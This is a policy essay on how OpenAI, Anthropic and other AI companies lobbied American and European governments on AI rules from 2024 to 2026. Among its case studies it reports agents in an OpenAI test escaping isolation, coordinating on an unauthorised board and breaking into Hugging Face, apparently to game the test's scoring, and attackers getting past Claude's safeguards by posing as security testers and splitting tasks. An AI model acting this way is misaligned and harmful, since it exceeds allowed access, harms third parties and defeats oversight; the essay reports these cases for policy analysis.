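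Lehane's case on copyright has a different weakness. He argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted material whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". He did not mention licences, although American companies could pay for the material and OpenAI was already doing so under agreements with publishers including the Associated Press and News Corp. Licensing everything might be too expensive or too slow, and that argument would have been useful to an official, but Lehane did not make it.

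Just Security's list of those who replied includes the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, so officials could hear the other side from them. On energy, the list includes no comparable representative for people who might pay higher electricity bills. Lehane mentioned them only in passing, when he cited disputes over which customers should pay for new power lines as a cause of delay.

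Anthropic made no request on copyright, even though authors were suing it at the time over the books it had used for training. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary of its ten-page response, lists six subjects, and copyright is not one of them. Anthropic may still have had an interest in the issue, because the protection OpenAI and Google wanted would have covered it too.

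A written request can also seem to conflict with what a company later says in public. In March 2025 Lehane, writing to the White House for OpenAI, supported government guarantees and loans to help finance AI infrastructure. That November, after a remark by OpenAI's finance chief caused a political row, Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The two statements can be reconciled, because Lehane was writing about the industry and partly about guaranteed purchases of computing power. But someone who read only Altman's statement would not have known that OpenAI had recommended such help.

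#### Whether the advice worked

The administration published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission, including those on energy and government use of AI. OpenAI and Google had asked for much the same, and the administration had wanted more energy production before any of the companies sent their advice. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic or anyone else influenced the plan.

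Anthropic had less success where it differed from the others. It had asked the government to restrict exports of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. The government began requiring export licences for the chip in April, but announced in July that it would grant them. Anthropic was still calling for strict export controls when the plan came out.

### Why export controls fit two motives

The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for the first stage of training a model but very good at generating text. Anthropic told the White House that this strength matters because newer training methods require a great deal of text generation. In these methods, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

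If a ban on exporting the H20 chip to China works, Chinese developers will improve their models more slowly. That would give American officials more time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also benefit Anthropic, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release models that customers can download for free instead of paying for Claude. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which called export controls essential for "national security and economic prosperity".

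Comparing the companies gives some support to the commercial explanation. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, complained that President Biden's export rule burdened cloud providers. OpenAI, which soon afterwards began a programme to build data centres with foreign governments, wanted most countries to be able to buy chips freely. Lehane described the world in terms of its "Total Addressable Market", a phrase from sales planning. Anthropic had no comparable cloud business and asked for the tightest rules. All three had access to much the same public evidence about China, but each took the position that suited its business.

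There is also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. No outsider has confirmed that figure. The policy also had a commercial benefit, because it made it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude. But a company that only wanted to hurt its competitors could have asked for the chip controls and kept selling to these customers.

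Anthropic's position also annoyed Nvidia, an important supplier. When Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Customs officers had reported cases of both kinds, but these involved small numbers of ordinary processors and graphics cards, not the large AI systems Nvidia had in mind. An official who heard from both companies would have learned that smuggling happens and that these examples were little evidence of its scale. Krishna and Morgan's model predicts this benefit from consulting advisers who lean in opposite directions.

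An official can judge the proposal without knowing Anthropic's motive, because independent analysts can estimate how many restricted chips reach China and how much a ban would slow developers there. The motive matters more for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how useful the H20 would be for its training methods.

### How the advice changed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for more restraint than they had in March 2025.

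#### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed three steps: AI developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

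The three steps offer very different evidence about Anthropic's motives. Outside evaluators might find embarrassing faults, and Anthropic accepted that risk by admitting them before it knew whether rivals would follow. How much the public benefits depends on who selects the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

Advice to coordinate is more ambiguous. If each company fears that caution will let another overtake it, an agreement to slow down could make all of them safer. It could also save them money and preserve the leading companies' advantage, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals for that reason. An official could ask whether the agreement would limit only dangerous experiments or also slow ordinary products, and whether a newcomer could join on the same terms. Anthropic gives up little by recommending international cooperation,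 because governments would have to do most of the work.

Eighteen months earlier Anthropic had urged the White House to "widen the U.S. AI lead". The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a country with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of losing it. In 2025 Anthropic had also predicted that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so it had expected the danger to become urgent around the time Amodei wrote. But a slower race would also suit a company already among the leaders.

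#### Lehane's memo

Lehane's memo on the 2028 election is unusual because he wrote it for a small audience. It went to about six possible presidential candidates, some members of Congress and other influential people, according to an anonymous source quoted by Politico and cited in DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*. Politico published the full text on 2 November, giving outsiders a rare view of what a company tells politicians in private.

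The memo has five themes: safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, the cost of living, and competition with China. Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* (2026) reports that, on safety, Lehane called for enforceable standards, independent evaluation and public oversight, with the power to restrict or shut down a system in extreme cases. In March 2025 he had wanted cooperation with government to be "purely voluntary". Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed that the new agenda differed from the old one, which focused on faster development and fewer obstacles.

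The change began before the memo. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called a real improvement on its predecessors. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Calvin liked the paper's ideas on auditing and incident reports. He also pointed to election spending by the super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president.

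OpenAI may have changed its mind because it saw new evidence of danger. Its own agents had broken into another company in July, and Anthropic's leaders also became more cautious during 2026. But Lehane's audience had also changed. In 2025 he was writing to an administration that wanted fewer rules, and in 2026 to candidates, many of them probably Democrats, whose voters were worried about AI.

OpenAI's advice on data centres and power supply hardly changed. In March 2025 Lehane asked for quicker construction of data centres and power lines. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same White House office, warning that the US had added only 51 gigawatts of power capacity. In November 2026 Lehane told presidential hopefuls not to support a moratorium on data centres. Advice that stays the same for different audiences is probably closer to a company's priorities than advice that varies. An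 official might therefore give more weight to OpenAI's new position on safety if the company repeated it to an administration that did not want to hear it.

Lehane supported his advice with polling that he had seen or carried out himself. According to Stanciuc, 66 per cent of voters supported continued AI development, including 53 per cent who wanted stronger safeguards, and another 24 per cent favoured a pause. The same figures also show that 77 per cent wanted either stronger safeguards or a pause, and only 13 per cent wanted development to continue without stronger safeguards. A candidate given this second summary would have reason to make a different speech.

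Polling and campaign advice of this kind are what Hall and Deardorff meant by a legislative subsidy. Lehane had offered similar help in public. In *How to Win as an AI Populist* (2026), he wrote that candidates in the midterm elections kept asking him what their AI agenda should be. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reported that his answers included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of the productivity gains from technology, and support for public-benefit companies. OpenAI already had a free version of ChatGPT and was already a public-benefit company, so the first and third ideas would have required little of it.

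Brennan made a similar criticism of the November memo. In it, Lehane discussed how workers might share in the wealth from AI, such as through training incentives and employee ownership, but Brennan found no real obligation on AI companies to share that wealth or to pay for the jobs their products replace.

The memo also contained a claim that OpenAI was well placed to make. Lehane wrote that the company's analysts had found influence operations, probably run by the Chinese Communist Party, that posted claims about AI data centres raising household electricity bills. Officials would want to know this, but they would also need to know how many Americans saw the posts, and to remember that propaganda can repeat a justified complaint.

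### Reports that only the companies could write

The best argument for company advice is that a developer can sometimes report a danger that no one else can see. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests and supported the finding through exercises with the American and British government institutes. It was also trying to sell the model to federal agencies, and a company with only that aim would have had little reason to volunteer this information.

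#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work.

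The victims could have seen that someone had broken in, but only Anthropic had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. Those records made the case useful for policy because they showed officials that a spy could get around a model's safeguards by splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks, and that Claude's unreliable answers still limited how much the attackers could automate. Later that month, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify about the attack.

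Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that others would need to look for the same attackers or confirm the report's account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that openly available models would be regulated out of existence. Meta released such models, so it had its own interest in how they were regulated.

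Neither criticism shows that the report was false. Anthropic published an embarrassing fact about its product, and soon afterwards corrected its overstatement of how fast the attack had run. But the report also advertised Claude's abilities and supported Anthropic's warnings about China, so it is weaker evidence of candour than a report that only hurt the company would be.

#### The Hugging Face incident

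OpenAI's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The attack was already public, so OpenAI did not choose to reveal it, but OpenAI had the records needed to explain it.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

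A rule that requires developers to test dangerous abilities before release could itself create danger if the test is badly contained. An official writing such a rule would learn from the incident that it should cover the security of the test as well as its results. Applying that lesson would add to OpenAI's costs, and because METR gave a separate account, the official does not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

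| Disclosure | Could the company have kept quiet? | Did outsiders check it? | Did it also help the company's case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on its model and biological weapons, 2025 | Probably | Yes, government institutes in two countries | Yes, it supported the request for government testing |
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, 2025 | Probably | Only in part | Yes, it supported warnings about China |
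| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 2026 | Not about the attack, but perhaps about the details | Yes, METR | Little |

Officials still cannot use these reports to judge how common such incidents are, because they do not know how many others the companies did not publish. A company that publishes every failure may look more dangerous than one that publishes none. If every company had to report incidents above the same threshold, and inspectors could check company records for unreported ones, officials could compare the companies fairly.

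## American AI safety bills: what companies asked for and what passed

A letter about a particular bill is easier to check than general advice of the kind the White House invited in 2025. A reader can compare the bill, the letter and the final law to see which clauses a company wanted to change and whether it succeeded.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. By that summer the bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and test its model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause one. A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued a developer that did not meet these requirements, even if no harm had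 occurred. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also proposed requiring outside audits from 2028.

Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI.

OpenAI (2024) also opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that national security agencies should handle risks such as biological weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies handling these risks but did not call any of the bill's duties too expensive or unworkable.

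Kwon also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said they would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to computing power for research, and fund AI education. None of these measures would have required OpenAI to make its models safer. A company that opposed state rules and waited for federal ones would have faced no binding rules for some time.

#### What Anthropic wanted changed

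Anthropic gave legislators much more detail. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but promised support if legislators made all fifteen changes it listed. Twelve would have removed or eased a duty, a penalty or an enforcement power. One would have corrected a clause that might have blocked outside testing, and another would have made companies publish their safety plans instead of filing them with the state.

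Only one change clearly added to developers' burdens. After a catastrophe, the quality of a company's safety plan would count in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic called this kind of liability the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from misusing a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse. It concluded that the state should let developers choose their own precautions and make them share the cost of a disaster if poor precautions contributed to it.

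Some of the letter drew on experience that legislators lacked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. That was a good reason to be wary of detailed rules written in advance. Other requests had obvious commercial appeal. Anthropic wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. It considered the section unrelated to catastrophes and may have been right, but the section would also have limited how Anthropic set its prices.

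The table shows what happened to seven of the requests in the August 2024 version of SB 1047 and in SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Largely granted | Largely granted, though plans must cover listed topics |
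| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly granted | Penalties for missing documents, false statements and broken promises |
| Count the quality of the plan when assigning liability for a catastrophe | Granted | Absent |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Refused | Granted, except for imminent threats |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | No such checks |
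| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Refused | Partly granted |

Zeff (2024) reports in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter signed by Dario Amodei, that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but said it was not certain.

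Amodei's letter is closer to honest brokering than most company advice. In it, he set out arguments on both sides and suggested other ways to reach the same goal, including private regulators and insurance rules. He also told Newsom that the bill's burden on companies like Anthropic would be manageable. But he wrote the letter after legislators had made many of the changes Anthropic wanted.

#### The veto

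Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, as OpenAI had wanted, but he rejected the company's main argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

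A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. He may have found that narrow scope easier to accept because SB 53 imposes lighter duties. He may also have had unstated reasons for the veto, since he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When a company gets what it asked for, it may have persuaded the governor, or he may have acted for his own reasons.

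### How company frameworks became law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a more modest bill, and the Senate passed it in May by 37 votes to none. The Assembly added the main duties on developers in its amendments of 5 September, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025).

Under the final text, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

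Before SB 53, a company that promised in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons, and then skipped the test, risked mainly its reputation. Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty. The law makes such promises binding but leaves their content to the company. This uses the developer's knowledge of its models, but it also rewards a company that promises little.

Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes beyond transparency by penalizing broken promises, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged that much every 40 minutes. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53 also does not make developers liable for harm that others do with their models. Anthropic therefore got most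 of the relief it had sought in 2024, but not the liability that was supposed to replace the dropped rules.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called it "a solid path" toward governing AI thoughtfully. It was the only major developer to endorse the bill in 2025, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site.

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules once it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, California would have had to accept OpenAI's signature on either document as proof of compliance.

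Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, and Lehane also wanted smaller developers exempted. But a signature does not show that a company is keeping its promises. The final law still required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Representative Doris Matsui noted in a letter that it also left room for alignment with future federal rules, and quoted OpenAI's approval of "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Matsui, 2025). Lehane later listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which blurs the difference between backing a bill and welcoming a law after it passes.

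The legislature's list of opponents includes no frontier developers, but it does include several trade associations, among them the Business Software Alliance, to which Microsoft belongs, and TechNet, whose members include Nvidia. Another association, the Chamber of Progress, said the bill would burden start-ups and criticized a $100 million threshold based on computing cost. The final text based its thresholds on revenue and computing operations instead, and applied its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

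#### New York's late changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The new version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also followed California in requiring companies to publish frameworks and in using a $500 million revenue threshold.

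OpenAI had pressed Hochul to align the bill with California's law, according to Terms.Law, and Curi reports that the company influenced both laws. That account fits New York better than California, which did not grant the main request in Lehane's letter. In New York, the companies benefited from smaller fines and the removal of a ban that could have stopped a product launch. But the state kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had called a distraction in 2024, and added an office to oversee developers.

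Copying California weakened some parts of New York's bill but broadened the range of risks it covered. The original text counted only harm that was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 has no such qualifiers and so applies to a broader set of risks.

### Preemption

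The effect of preemption depends on whether the national law sets a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year. A ceiling would cancel the Illinois rule, while a floor would leave it in force and override only weaker rules.

In March 2025 OpenAI offered the White House voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws on frontier model security. It called that relief one of the "liability protections" the government could provide (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lehane said that, in return for taking part, a company should not "have to go through the state stuff". He also argued that China would benefit if American companies had to obey burdensome state laws (Fortune, 2025).

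That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without creating national safety rules. Press reports said that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft favoured the moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy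 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

xAI took its case to court. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a lighter law based on giving notice. xAI benefited from the change, but the timing does not show whether its lawsuit, the government's, or doubts within Colorado caused the rewrite.

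The administration also intervened in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed duties and size thresholds much like California's. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told a Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

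#### Congress in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with national duties for developers. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported that 203 state lawmakers protested and that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused the sponsors of replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

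OpenAI was friendlier. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the work of Obernolte and Trahan was a productive step and that many of its provisions were worthy of support.

Obernolte and Franklin introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent evaluation and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what California, New York and Illinois had required of frontier developers. It would leave other state powers intact, such as the power to protect children.

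After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed turning the ceiling into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The new version would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors.

The main industry opponent of differing state rules that month was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was tax revenue it expected from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

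CCIA's practical argument is stronger. At a debate on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, described laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He also warned of heavy costs for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia answered that a three-year freeze was "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's example concerned online safety in general, so it is little evidence about the frontier laws, whose main duties are very similar and fall on a few wealthy companies.

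### What the companies backed in 2026

#### Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on liability in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have given it legal protection in cases of large-scale harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, which relied on a report in Wired. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, also reported that the companies backed opposing bills.

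Both companies had taken similar positions before. OpenAI had sought liability protection in March 2025, and Anthropic had proposed in 2024 that developers with poor safety plans should share the liability for catastrophes. Anthropic's position is better evidence of motive, because the liability protection would have covered its own models too. But Anthropic might still have expected to gain if it thought its precautions were better than its rivals', since lawsuits would then have hurt its rivals more.

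The companies agreed about another Illinois bill, SB 315, which became law. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald that it had discussed the bill with legislators while it was being developed. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, while that bill was pending. Even so, Encode's Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for the audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

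An audit like this can catch a company that breaks its promises but may do less about weak promises, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, which leaves most of the framework to the company. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

#### Two strategies for the states

Anthropic and OpenAI now support many of the same state laws but seem to want different things from them. Terms.Law describes Anthropic's approach as a ratchet, in which each state's law goes further than the last. In Massachusetts, for example, Anthropic backed a requirement that outside evaluators examine catastrophic risks, enforced by the attorney general. A federal ceiling on such requirements would prevent states from going further.

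OpenAI wants state laws to stay alike until Congress adopts them as a national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism". In July Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and against conducting technical reviews that he thought federal experts should handle. He had a fair point about expertise, since a state office may lack access to classified information about weapons. But identical laws would also save OpenAI money and protect it from stricter rules in individual states.

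In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules on testing, security and incident reports. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 requires synthetic DNA sellers to follow federal screening standards, to make it harder to order the ingredients of a biological weapon.

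OpenAI announced its support after the final votes, so the endorsement could not change the bills' texts. At most, it could have encouraged Newsom to sign them. He signed two of the four at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The Next Web criticised OpenAI's national proposal as a set of rules that a large company could easily meet but a smaller one would need a new department to satisfy. Lehane had asked Congress to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working well behind the frontier, so the criticism applies better to a new company that tries to compete at the frontier. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions, which could include suspending an AI company from operating in the state.

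#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Illinois already required independent audits by law, so the accord mainly extended a weaker version of that idea to companies that had not supported it. Signing was also easy. Six companies with different businesses and different views on state regulation accepted the same text, so each signature is poor evidence of what that company would accept as a legal duty.

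### Is Anthropic using fear to capture regulators?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Amodei answered the charge in October 2025, saying that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because many of them were its customers.

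SB 53's thresholds support Amodei's position. A start-up that builds a product on Claude trains no frontier model and has no duties under the law. A company that trains a frontier model before its revenue reaches $500 million has lighter duties, mainly a public report on the model's intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The full duties apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors.

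Among those large companies, a fixed cost takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company at the threshold, but only 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's in 2025. A new frontier developer would notice the expense when it crossed the threshold, but 1 per cent of revenue is a weak barrier for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

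Anthropic's requests in 2024 also suggest that it was not trying to shut out newcomers. Most would have made SB 1047 cheaper to comply with. One would have raised the amount a company could spend adapting another developer's model before the bill applied to it, so the bill would have covered fewer small companies. In June 2025 Jack Clark likewise worried that New York's original fines could hurt smaller companies. A developer that wanted to shut out newcomers, as Stigler's theory or Yandle's story of the bootleggers would predict, had reason to ask for more expensive rules that covered more small companies.

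Sacks could reply that Anthropic benefits in other ways. It already had a safety framework, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a large rival without one. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and recruits. These advantages amount to capture only if the resulting law harms the public, and Sacks identifies no such harm in the charge Pigman quotes.

Whether the accusation of fear-mongering is fair depends on whether the warnings were reasonable. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. Fifteen months later Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign. That supports his general warning, though the campaign did far less harm than the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Anthropic was also the main source of evidence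 for the campaign.

The letters and laws offer little support for the claim that Anthropic used state safety laws to burden smaller competitors. They cannot show why Anthropic acted or what legislators would have written without the company.

### Does OpenAI support regulation only in general?

Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year in a letter from Kwon. Two days later, former employees criticized this inconsistency in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). Their criticism also fits OpenAI's record for most of the following year. The company sought protection from state laws in March 2025, and in August it asked California to accept its other commitments as compliance.

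Since then OpenAI has supported specific laws that bind it, including mandatory annual audits in Illinois. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills before but reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Events explain only some of the shift. Lehane praised the Illinois audits on 15 July, five days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, so the incident cannot have caused that endorsement. It may well explain a later request that developers be required to notify any organisation whose security their models breach.

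OpenAI seems to have dropped its stated objection rather than waited for a better-drafted bill that met it. In 2024, Kwon argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. The laws that OpenAI supported in 2026 were state laws on frontier models, and some contained requirements similar to those in SB 1047, such as outside audits.

Politics probably mattered more. After the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, OpenAI could no longer expect Congress to override state laws soon. Politico described the state campaign as a backup strategy, adopted because the industry's efforts in Washington were failing. Lehane also knew from his polling that most voters wanted stronger safeguards or a pause. If states were going to regulate anyway, OpenAI had good reason to help them write laws that were similar from state to state and that it could accept. Some of its leaders may also have come to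 believe in those laws, but the public record would look the same whether or not they had.

OpenAI's position on liability has changed much less. It asked for legal protection in March 2025, and in April 2026 it supported a bill that offered it. SB 53, the model for the state laws OpenAI now praises, does not make developers pay for harm that others cause with their models. OpenAI has therefore accepted duties with predictable costs, such as publishing, reporting and submitting to audits, but has resisted liability for a catastrophe, whose cost it cannot predict.

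Trahan's proposed national floor would test OpenAI's new position. In September Lehane wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements". The floor would give OpenAI the mandatory federal rules it has requested but let every state demand more. By supporting it, OpenAI would give up the protection from stricter state laws that it first sought in 2025.

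## The EU AI Act: private requests compared with public positions

Most of the American letters were public from the start. In Europe, journalists and campaigners used freedom-of-information laws to obtain papers that companies had sent privately to the European Commission and national governments. These papers show what the companies asked for, and comparing drafts of the law can show whether it then changed. As with the American bills, neither proves that the requests caused the changes.

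The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It wanted to ban a few uses of AI and place strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The maker of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a formal assessment before selling it. The proposal did not settle how to treat general-purpose models, which can be used to screen job applicants or to write poems. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states meet, then had to amend and approve the text.

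### OpenAI's 2022 paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials. Perrigo (2023) made the paper public the following June in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

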